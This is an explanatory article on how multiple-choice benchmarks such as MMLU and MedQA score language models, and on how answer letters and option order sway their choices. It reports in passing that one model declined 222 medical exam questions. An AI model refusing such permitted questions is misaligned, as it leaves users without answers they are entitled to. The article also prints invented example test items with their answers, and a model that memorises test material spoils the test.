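# Answer labels and exam-style tests: what multiple-choice scores say about language models

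## How is a language model given a multiple-choice test?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It calculates what is likely to come next in a given piece of text. Researchers and companies test these models with questions whose answers they already know. Many of the questions come from exams written for people, including those for doctors and lawyers. The scores appear in company announcements and rankings, and people cite them when arguing about whether a model is fit to advise patients or clients.

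A language model takes in text and produces probabilities for the next piece of text, so the tester has to decide how to turn those probabilities into a choice of answer.

### One question as the model receives it

The text a tester gives a model is called the prompt. The questions in this prompt are invented, but its opening line and closing "Answer:" follow the pattern that *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) set for MMLU, a widely cited test.

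```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about medicine.

Lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?
A. Vitamin A
B. Vitamin C
C. Vitamin D
D. Vitamin K
Answer: B

Which treatment should a patient with anaphylaxis receive first?
A. Oral antihistamine
B. Oxygen
C. Intramuscular adrenaline
D. Intravenous corticosteroid
Answer:
```

The four treatments under the anaphylaxis question are its options. Each option has a label, which here is a letter from A to D, a position in the list, and content, which is the text after the label. Labels are usually printed in order, so C always comes third, and a model that tends to choose the letter C would give the same answers as one that tends to choose the third option. The answer key, which is not included in the prompt, is the tester's record of the correct option for each question. The correct option for the anaphylaxis question is C.

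The scurvy question, with its answer filled in, is a worked example. It shows that a single letter should follow "Answer:", but it contains nothing useful about anaphylaxis. Hendrycks and colleagues put up to five worked examples before each question. Researchers call this few-shot testing and call a test without examples zero-shot.

### From probabilities to an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Testers have three main ways to turn these probabilities into an answer.

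In label scoring, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token after "Answer:". The label with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, even if that probability is low. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 this way. Spacing also matters, because most models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. *OLMES*, a proposed standard for model testing (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), therefore puts a space before each printed label so that it is the same token as the letter in the answer.

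Text scoring uses the probability of each option's full wording instead of its letter. The tester usually leaves the list of options out of the prompt, places each option in turn after "Answer:", and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The option with the highest result is taken as the model's answer. OpenAI's researchers introduced the method with GPT-3, which scored much better this way than with a lettered list. The method cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing without the other options in view. Some testers print the options, with or without labels, and still score the wording. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares these variants.

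Suppose that one model, given the anaphylaxis question, produces the following invented figures.

| Option | Probability of the label | Probability of the full wording | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oral antihistamine | 0.17 | 0.004 | −0.31 |
| B. Oxygen | 0.10 | 0.030 | −0.58 |
| C. Intramuscular adrenaline | 0.58 | 0.012 | −0.18 |
| D. Intravenous corticosteroid | 0.08 | 0.002 | −0.24 |

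Label scoring gives the right answer, C. (The label probabilities add up to 0.93 because the rest goes to other tokens, which the tester ignores.) Text scoring of the same model gives "Oxygen", which is wrong. "Oxygen" is one short, common word, while the correct treatment is a longer phrase that loses some probability to the many other wordings with the same meaning, such as "epinephrine" or "an adrenaline injection in the thigh".

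Testers know about this tilt towards short answers and correct for it. One correction takes the logarithm of the phrase's probability and divides it by the number of characters, which produces the last column. The figure closest to zero wins, and the answer is C again. Another correction compares the probability of the phrase after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:":

score = log [ P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "Answer:") ]

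If "Oxygen" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the bare prompt and "Intramuscular adrenaline" has a probability of 1 in a million, the question has made "Oxygen" 30 times more likely and "Intramuscular adrenaline" 12,000 times more likely, so "Intramuscular adrenaline" is chosen by a wide margin. Gu and colleagues compared four such rules, including no correction, and recommended different ones for different tests.

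These choices affect published results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues found published scores for Llama 3 8B of 60.2% with text scoring and 78.6% with label scoring. Developers of small models often need text scoring, because a model trained only to predict text may not be able to handle the lettered format at all. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, deals with this by running both methods on each model and keeping the better result.

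The third method is free generation. The model writes a reply, often with some reasoning first, and a program or a person extracts the answer. This is now the usual way to test the leading models, partly because some services don't return probabilities. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's service returned only text, so they had to compare the first token the model wrote with the answer key. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses structured written answers because first-token probabilities are brittle. The instructions commonly tell the model to end with a line reading "ANSWER:" and a letter, as in Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*.

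Extracting a letter from a model's written reply can introduce errors. Asked about anaphylaxis, a model might reply that the patient needs adrenaline in the thigh immediately, without giving a letter. A program that searches for a letter would mark this reply wrong, although the treatment is correct. Label scoring always yields one of the four letters, but a model that writes its own reply can also decline to answer, and the tester must then decide whether to count the refusal as wrong.

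### Why testers settled on this format

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces multiple choice to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Hand marking limited its use until researchers working with IBM built marking machines. The format then spread through schools, university admissions and driving tests.

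Language model researchers adopted multiple-choice tests partly because checking a letter against a key takes almost no effort and needs no expert. Hendrycks and colleagues said they chose multiple choice over written answers because free text is hard to grade. The format also works early in a model's training, when harder tasks such as writing code give little useful signal. And because people have sat many of the same exams, a model's score can be compared with a pass mark or a strong candidate's result.

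Because the multiple-choice format is convenient, it is more common in tests than in everyday use of language models. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple-choice tasks made up 79% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and 71% of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they estimated that users asked the model to judge or compare answers in only about 7% of requests, and to write something in nearly all the rest.

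### MMLU and MedQA

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of two exam-based tests that recur in research on this subject. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams.

The Professional Medicine part of MMLU uses practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam that American doctors must pass. In one, a man has low blood calcium after surgeons remove his thyroid, and the candidate must identify which damaged blood vessel caused it. Professional Law consists of short hypothetical cases. In one, a salesman ignores a sign warning trespassers off and drives up to a house, where a buried explosive injures him. The candidate must decide whether he can recover damages from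 the owner. Each option begins with "Yes" or "No" and then gives a condition or a reason, so the candidate has to find the right legal ground as well as the right outcome.

Random guessing on MMLU yields 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for online workers with no special training and estimated expert performance at 89.8%. The expert estimate combines 95th-percentile scores from human test-takers (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) with educated guesses for subjects that had no such data. Claims that a model has passed "expert level" on MMLU therefore rely on a threshold that is partly guesswork.

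MedQA covers only medicine. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected its questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Some ask for a single fact, but many describe a patient at length. One describes a 27-year-old man who has pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The right option is the bacterium that causes chlamydia, and the wrong ones include lupus and tuberculosis.

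For the American and mainland Chinese questions, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random and shuffled the rest, to stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law. The letter beside a correct answer in those parts of MedQA is therefore random. They intended the test to be open-book and supplied textbooks for programs to search. Current use is often simpler. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, keeps only the American questions, and Okonkwo and colleagues gave their models no reference material.

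Scores on both tests have risen close to the maximum. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of progress, reports MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Some sites that compare models have since dropped MMLU from their rankings because it no longer separates them. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options instead of four, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* already lists fifteen models above 87% on it, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.2%.

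The best program of 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA's American questions. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in *From Small to Large*, some small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, all above the human pass mark of 60%. Okonkwo and colleagues reported 96.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The way refusals are counted can greatly affect a model's score. Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, declined to answer 222 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 79.7% when refusals were counted as errors, the lowest of the four models tested, and 96.6% on the questions it answered, the highest. Neither score is quite comparable with the other models' scores, because it refused mostly basic-science questions, which changed the mix of questions that remained.

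Memorisation of public questions is a weak explanation for models' high scores on recent exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the Japanese medical licensing exam, including a version whose official questions and answers were released after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. Overall accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 97.2%, and no model did significantly worse on the new version than on one from 2019.

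### Consistency and validity

A high score leaves doubts about consistency and validity. Consistency is whether a model gives the same answer when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. If a tester moves adrenaline from C to the top of the list and the model still answers C, it is now recommending a different treatment. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. A model might choose adrenaline in every ordering and still fail to help a parent who types that a child's lips are swelling after eating peanuts, but who doesn't know the word anaphylaxis or have four treatments to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can choose correctly by reasoning through a case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question, and that these imply very different clinical ability.

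Any such score raises two questions. The first is whether it reflects the content of the answers or the letters and positions attached to them. The second is whether a high score on an exam-style test shows safe professional judgement, as people assume. Safe professional judgement here means the ability to recognise which actions risk harm in a real situation and to choose or advise accordingly.

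## Do models follow the label, the position or the content?

Labels usually run in order, so on an ordinary test a preference for the letter C looks the same as a preference for third place. Reordering the options doesn't help, because C is still the label on the third one.

In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested a set of models on questions from Chilean teachers' exams. They gave each model every question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Some models did worse when the correct answer was option D. The researchers pointed out that their method could not distinguish a bias against the letter D from a bias against the last position.

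Whether a model follows the label or the position also matters outside exams. Letters are mostly a feature of tests and a tester can remove them, but position is harder to remove. A doctor who asks a model to choose between four treatments has to name one of them first.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position, a tester has to change one and keep the other fixed. The table shows four versions of the anaphylaxis question and the answers of two imaginary models, one that always picks the letter C and one that always picks the third option.

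| Version | Options in printed order | Always picks C | Always picks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A antihistamine, B oxygen, C adrenaline, D corticosteroid | Adrenaline | Adrenaline |
| Ordinary reordering | A corticosteroid, B adrenaline, C oxygen, D antihistamine | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Relabelling | D antihistamine, C oxygen, B adrenaline, A corticosteroid | Oxygen | Adrenaline |
| Reordering with labels attached | D corticosteroid, C adrenaline, B oxygen, A antihistamine | Adrenaline | Oxygen |

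A model that followed only the content would pick adrenaline every time. Ordinary reordering affects the imaginary label-following and position-following models in the same way, but researchers can tell them apart by relabelling the options or by reordering them with their labels attached. Real models are more complicated, so researchers count how often their answers change over hundreds or thousands of questions.

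Testers can also remove the letters or put the same mark, such as a dash, before every option. Any remaining effect of order cannot come from the letters. But the model then has no printed letter to answer with. Usually it has to write out the option, or the tester has to score the wording, and that change could itself affect the result.

### The letter experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question. They tested GPT-3.5, which was then behind ChatGPT, and nineteen open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

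The models chose some letters more often than others. On 1,000 MMLU questions, where each letter was the correct answer 250 times, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time.

Counting letters in this way can mislead if the answer key uses one letter more than the others. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated a model's accuracy separately for the questions whose answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies, a measure called RStd. Accuracies of 60%, 65%, 75% and 80% give an RStd of about 8, and equal accuracies give zero.

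They then shuffled the letters over the options, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. This way, a preference for third place could not be mistaken for a preference for C. In a separate test, they removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 had an RStd of 5.5 with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. The pattern was similar on ARC-Challenge.

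Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was token bias, meaning that the model gives some letters more probability than others regardless of the options' content. Position had a smaller and less regular effect. Some letters being correct more often in the training text cannot be the whole explanation for token bias, because Llama models of different sizes, trained on the same data, leaned towards different letters.

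Removing the letters lowered RStd on MMLU by 6.4 points on average, but the effect varied by model. RStd fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for Llama 13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B.

The experiment also has two weaknesses as a test of cause. With the open models, removing the letters meant switching from label scoring to text scoring, which may explain some of the improvement. Shuffling the letters avoids that problem but averages out any effect of position instead of measuring it. The results are good evidence that a letter bias exists, but weak evidence that position matters little. All twenty models date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

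*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of letter and position separately and reached a different conclusion. The researchers reversed the letters while keeping the options in place, then reversed the options while keeping each one's letter attached. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons across six tests. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31% of its answers when the order was reversed and 24% when the letters were reversed. Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

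The two teams tested different releases of GPT-3.5, and their findings are compatible. RStd measures a steady lean in one direction, while a count of changed answers also includes changes that cancel out, such as a move from B to C on one question and from C to B on another. Letters may have caused most of GPT-3.5's steady lean, while the order of the options may have caused more of its individual changes.

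The direction of a position effect can also depend on the task. In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to sort texts into categories and shuffled the list of categories before every request. ChatGPT tended to choose categories near the top of the list, although on MMLU it had favoured option C.

### Choices with no better option

On a real question, a model's answer can reflect both its knowledge and any preference it has for a letter or position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) removed the effect of knowledge by offering choices in which no option was better. One set of options was ZK, MP, RV and QT. They told the model that these were arbitrary identifiers with no meaning and asked it to choose one. They sent each model 50 requests, varying the order of the options.

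One version of Cohere's Command model followed the label, choosing RV in 47 of its 48 usable replies, wherever RV stood in the list. Grok 3, from xAI, chose the first option in all 50 of its replies, even though that option was RV only 11 times, so it was following the position.

Satla and Nagaraj repeated this with 59 model versions, several sets of identifiers and three tasks: choosing an option, ranking all of them, and choosing with an explanation. In 743 of the 1,053 combinations of version, task and identifiers that had enough usable replies, the choices were more uneven than would be likely by chance. On average, the most popular option received 54% of the choices, compared with 25% in an even split.

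Models had no general preference for the first option. Of the 711 conditions in which such a preference could be tested, models chose the first option unusually often in 266 and unusually rarely in 211.

The prompt allowed any option and did not ask for a random one, so even a model that answered RV fifty times made no error. The even split is only a baseline for measuring how strong a preference is. A strong preference here may not extend to real questions. For 17 versions, Satla and Nagaraj could compare the unevenness of these arbitrary choices with how often answers to real questions changed after relabelling or reordering, and found no clear relationship.

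The paper's example prompt also numbers its options from 1 to 4. If all the prompts did so, Grok 3 may have been following the label 1 rather than the first position.

Models showed stronger preferences when the identifiers had some meaning. Choices were uneven in 55% of conditions with codes such as RV, and in 78% of those with familiar words such as "risky", although the models were told to ignore what the words meant. In a different kind of system, a meaningful name can outweigh the content. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) covers specialised models that choose among options. Some of these models receive each option as a name followed by a definition. One model's accuracy on classification tasks fell to 14% when the names contradicted the definitions, but was 81% when the names were deleted and the definitions left unchanged. Another model, which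 normally received only definitions, became sensitive to names as soon as the researchers added them to its input. This is an extreme case, because a bare letter on an exam carries far less meaning than a name.

### Questions with no meaning

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, removed the meaning from the question as well. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions. Each is a string of five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words each. One option, picked at random, counts as correct, so a model should score about 25%.

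Thirteen open models scored about 25% when the correct options were placed at random. When the researchers put the correct option in the same place in every question, including the five worked examples in the prompt, some models scored above 95% and none averaged less than 40%. The models had picked up the pattern from the worked examples. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, explicitly referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning.

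After five examples with the answer C, C is a sensible guess for a meaningless sixth question. The experiment shows that models can use such a pattern when the content doesn't help, but we can infer little from it about how often the pattern would override content they understand.

Nowak and colleagues separated letters from positions by comparing four formats. The options had either letters or identical dashes before them, and the model answered either by letter or in the full words of the option. Replacing the letters with dashes lowered the scores somewhat, but asking for the full words lowered them more. When models had to answer in full words, six of the thirteen averaged close to 25% even with the letters still in the list, and eight did when dashes replaced the letters.

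Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above 25% in all four formats. When the options were marked with identical dashes and the answers were given in full text, position was the only pattern the models could still use.

### Order effects without labels

Models that take both images and text show the same persistence on questions that do have answers. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 191 questions about pictures, with the options in every possible order (24 orders for a question with four options). They used three formats and counted the questions on which the model chose the same content in every order.

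| Printed list | Tester scores | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|
| With letters | The letter | 17.3% |
| With letters | The wording | 46.1% |
| Without letters | The wording | 61.3% |

The middle row gives the comparison that Zheng and colleagues lacked for their open models. Scoring the wording raised consistency by 29 percentage points without changing the printed list, and removing the letters added another 15. If Zheng's models behaved similarly, a good part of their improvement came from the scoring.

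Even without letters, LLaVA's choice depended on the order of the options for 39% of the questions. One question asks which cartoon character appears on a clock. When the wrong options trade places and the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, stays second, the model switches from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny, with or without letters. A test that only compares different positions for the correct answer would miss this change.

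LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small model from 2023 that answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so it often had too little knowledge to keep its choice the same when the options were reordered. But two newer small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, were also sensitive to order, both with and without letters.

### Which influence is strongest in which models?

The letter was probably the strongest superficial influence on most open models of 2023 when they answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Zheng's evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the scoring changed. For commercial chat models of the same period, the order of the options changed more individual answers than the letters did.

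Satla and Nagaraj also tested newer models on 60 reasoning questions with correct answers, such as working out a date. They relabelled and reordered the options separately, and repeated the original prompt to see how many answers would change anyway. In eighteen model versions, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, relabelling changed about 7 more answers per hundred than repetition did, and reordering about 8 more. In ten versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the figures were about 12 and 17. Reordering changed slightly more answers than relabelling in both groups, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to say that order matters at least as much as the label.

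In a further thirteen versions, including o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, by contrast, relabelling and reordering each changed less than one extra answer per hundred. These models almost always followed the content on these questions. A likely explanation is that models such as o3 reason at length before they answer, but the groups also differed in their settings, and Satla and Nagaraj did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

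Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on reasoning in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answers to MMLU questions in each of the four positions in turn and tested models ranging from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Moving the answer generally had less effect on larger models and on models asked to think step by step. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The letter and position changed together, so two opposite effects could in principle have cancelled out, but Satla and Nagaraj's separate tests make that unlikely for the strongest models.

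Even a large model may not follow the content. With thinking mode off, GPT-5.2's accuracy on English questions varied by 3.6 percentage points depending on the position of the correct answer, but on the same kind of questions in Chinese it varied by 20.8 points.

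## How far do scores move when options are relabelled or reordered?

Relabelling or reordering the options can change many of a model's answers but barely change its score, because the answers that become right offset those that become wrong. Researchers therefore use other measures alongside accuracy.

### Accuracy, flip rate and RStd

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses an option with different content when the options are reordered. RStd, which Zheng and colleagues used to study letter preferences, is the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer.

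Testers often rotate the options to measure flip rate and RStd. Each rotation moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place, while the letters A to D stay in order. Over the four rotations of a four-option question, the correct answer appears once in each position.

Suppose a model answers four questions in all four rotations and gets each question wrong once, with the correct answer in a different position each time.

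| | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Question 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Question 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model gets 12 of 16 answers right, so its accuracy is 75%. Accuracy is the same in every column, so RStd is 0. But the model changes its choice on every question, which makes the flip rate 100%. A tester who saw only the accuracy and RStd would think that order made no difference.

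When a tester uses all the rotations, an RStd above 0 means the model changed its choice on at least one question. If it never changed its choice, it would get each question right in every column or wrong in every column, and RStd would be 0.

RStd is harder to interpret when a tester shows each question in only one order, because the correct answers at each position then come from different questions, some harder than others. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) used one method that showed the model a single option at a time, so position could not affect the answer. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, still had an RStd of 3.2 on MMLU. Much of this came from options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 questions, and it was option D in 37 of them.

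Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because a model tested on 24 orderings of a question has more chances to change its answer than one tested on two.

### Best and worst orderings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported some of the largest effects in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on three parts of MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of logic puzzles. They used the answer key to search for the option orders that would give each model its highest and lowest possible scores.

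| Test | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

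These ranges are much wider than the change a tester should expect from shuffling the options once. The best score counts every question the model gets right in at least one ordering, and the worst score counts only those it gets right in every ordering. A random shuffle helps on some questions and hurts on others, so most of the changes cancel out.

GPT-4 scored 53.4% on law questions with the options in the worst orders and 78.2% with the best, so the order decided whether it was right on about 25% of the questions. If the test had 1,000 questions and GPT-4 had an even chance on each of the 248 that depended on order, random shuffles would give an average score of 65.8%, very close to the 66.1% it got with the usual order. The standard deviation would be √(248 × ½ × ½), or about 8 questions, so 95% of shuffles would land within 1.6 percentage points of the average, even though the best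 and worst scores are 25 points apart.

This calculation treats the questions as independent coin tosses. Scores can move further if a model tends to choose one position and the correct answer is often in that position. They also move further on short tests: with 100 questions, half of them dependent on option order, the standard deviation is 3.5 points.

The gap is still useful as a count of the questions on which a model has no stable answer. It was larger on tests where the models made more errors. More than 60% of the questions that were unstable for GPT-4 were also unstable for InstructGPT. Some of these questions are ambiguous. In one, the options for describing most items in retail stores, even when they are on sale, include both "overpriced" and "expensive".

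### Effects on rankings

People often use test scores to choose between models, so a small change in score matters more if it changes the ranking. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked eleven open models on MMLU and found that small changes to the format could move a model by up to eight places.

Besides shuffling, the changes behind that well-known figure included replacing the letters with rare symbols, scoring the wording of the options, and putting every correct answer in position B. This last change can have a large effect. Llama 2 7B Chat normally scored 46.4%, which put it tenth. With every correct answer at B, it scored 69.4% and came second, ahead of a Llama 2 model ten times its size. With every correct answer at D, it scored 28.2%. A model that leans towards B gains a great deal when every correct answer is there, but ordinary answer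 keys spread the correct answers across positions.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested random shuffling separately, on three MMLU subjects with about 300 questions in total. They chose these subjects so that they could check every question by hand and rewrite options such as "Both A and B", which stop making sense when the order changes. Five of the eleven models changed rank. Yi-6B fell furthest, from third to ninth, as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%. Most of the other models moved one place or not at all. The models scored between 24% and 45% on the shuffled questions, where guessing gives 25%, and many were only a point or two apart. With so few questions and such close scores, chance could produce many of the smaller moves.

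Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answer options across MMLU twice and reported lower accuracy for all ten open models they tested. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

The title is misleading, because the second figure in each pair is the share of questions that the model got right both before and after a shuffle, averaged over the two shuffles, rather than its accuracy on the shuffled test. That share cannot exceed the original accuracy, even if the model does just as well on the shuffled test. A model that guessed at random would score 25% on both versions, but only 6.25% on this measure.

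Llama 3 70B Instruct lost 5 correct answers per hundred questions when the order of the options changed, and Gemma lost almost 14. Either model may have gained as many on other questions. The losses were larger in subjects that involve problem-solving, such as high school mathematics. Gupta and colleagues also reported that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Shuffling removes that order, so the models may have lost some answers because the list was less natural rather than because the correct answer had moved.

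### Four small models in 2026

Hanna and Feng report accuracy, flip rate and RStd for the same models on the same questions. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, 20 from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge. They gave the models each question with its options in every rotation and required them to reply with only a letter.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
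|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 |

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are close to the invented four-question example. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly depended on the position of the correct answer, so it would look almost perfectly stable if measured by RStd alone, but its answers changed on more than a fifth of the questions.

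The flip rate closely follows the error rate. In all eight combinations of model and test, it is 1.1 to 1.5 times the share of questions the model got wrong in the standard order. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's finding that order matters most where a model is unsure, and it helps explain why every model flipped less on the easier ARC questions.

Llama 3.1 8B got 41% of the MMLU questions wrong in the standard order but changed its answer on 55% when the options were reordered, so it must have changed answers that were correct in the standard order on at least 14% of the questions.

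Reordering could inflate these flip rates by breaking some questions. In the MMLU sample, 78 questions (7%) have an option such as "all of the above", which stops making sense when it is moved to the top of the list. These questions are too few to account for most of the flips.

Random variation may also explain some of the flips. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Hanna and Feng sent 100 of the MMLU questions four times with the options in the same order. GPT-4.1 mini never changed its answer, Qwen changed one, Claude three and Llama ten. Random variation therefore explains few of the flips in three of the models and perhaps a fifth of Llama's.

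### Counting changes beyond an exact repeat

A nearly unchanged score after the options are shuffled is weak evidence that a model ignores their order. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), a paper on multi-step medical questions, reports that a single shuffle of the options changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model tested, and concludes that the models do not depend strongly on the position of the answers. But newly correct answers can offset newly incorrect ones, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many answers changed.

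Satla and Nagaraj tracked individual answers in their experiment on 60 reasoning questions. They also repeated each original prompt exactly. They relabelled a question with five options by changing the letters from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, A while keeping the options in place. They reordered it by moving the last option to the top with its letter still attached.

Fifty of the questions had an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on these both before and after relabelling, but it changed 11 answers. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. It answered only 31 questions correctly in the original, relabelled and reordered versions alike.

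GPT-4o also changed four answers when it received the identical prompt again. Relabelling can't explain those four, so the best estimate is that it added seven changes in fifty questions, or 14 per hundred. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example after seeing the results because it shows the cancellation clearly, so it is a less reliable measure of the typical effect.

They made the same subtraction across 41 model versions in three groups. The table gives the extra changes per hundred answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

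| Group | Versions | After relabelling | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, GPT-OSS and others | 18 | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 10 | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
| o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | 13 | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

On the 50 objective questions, reordering changed 113 of 500 answers in the second group, compared with 26 for an exact repeat. Of the 113 changes, 48 made a wrong answer right, 33 made a right answer wrong, and 32 replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy therefore rose by 3 points.

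Satla and Nagaraj requested temperature 0 for the first two groups in the table but sent no temperature setting for the third, so the models in that group used a default that the researchers did not know. No version appears in more than one group, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the settings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-4o and then suddenly improved. The release order doesn't fit that history either, since GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.1 but has far fewer extra changes.

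The 60 questions are also a narrow test. They come from a public collection of puzzles on topics such as dates and moving objects, and the models may have seen them in training. Satla and Nagaraj tried only one relabelling and one reordering of each question, so other arrangements could have produced more changes.

### Has the effect shrunk?

The effect of reordering has shrunk a lot for the strongest reasoning models, and almost none is left on the objective questions. In the third group, which includes models as recent as GPT-5.6, reordering changed 2 of 645 answers to these questions, and an exact repeat changed 1.

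Reordering the options still substantially changes the scores of small models and some large ones. *Medmarks* ran nearly all of its multiple-choice medical tests three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Smaller models generally had a wider gap between their best and worst scores across the three runs.

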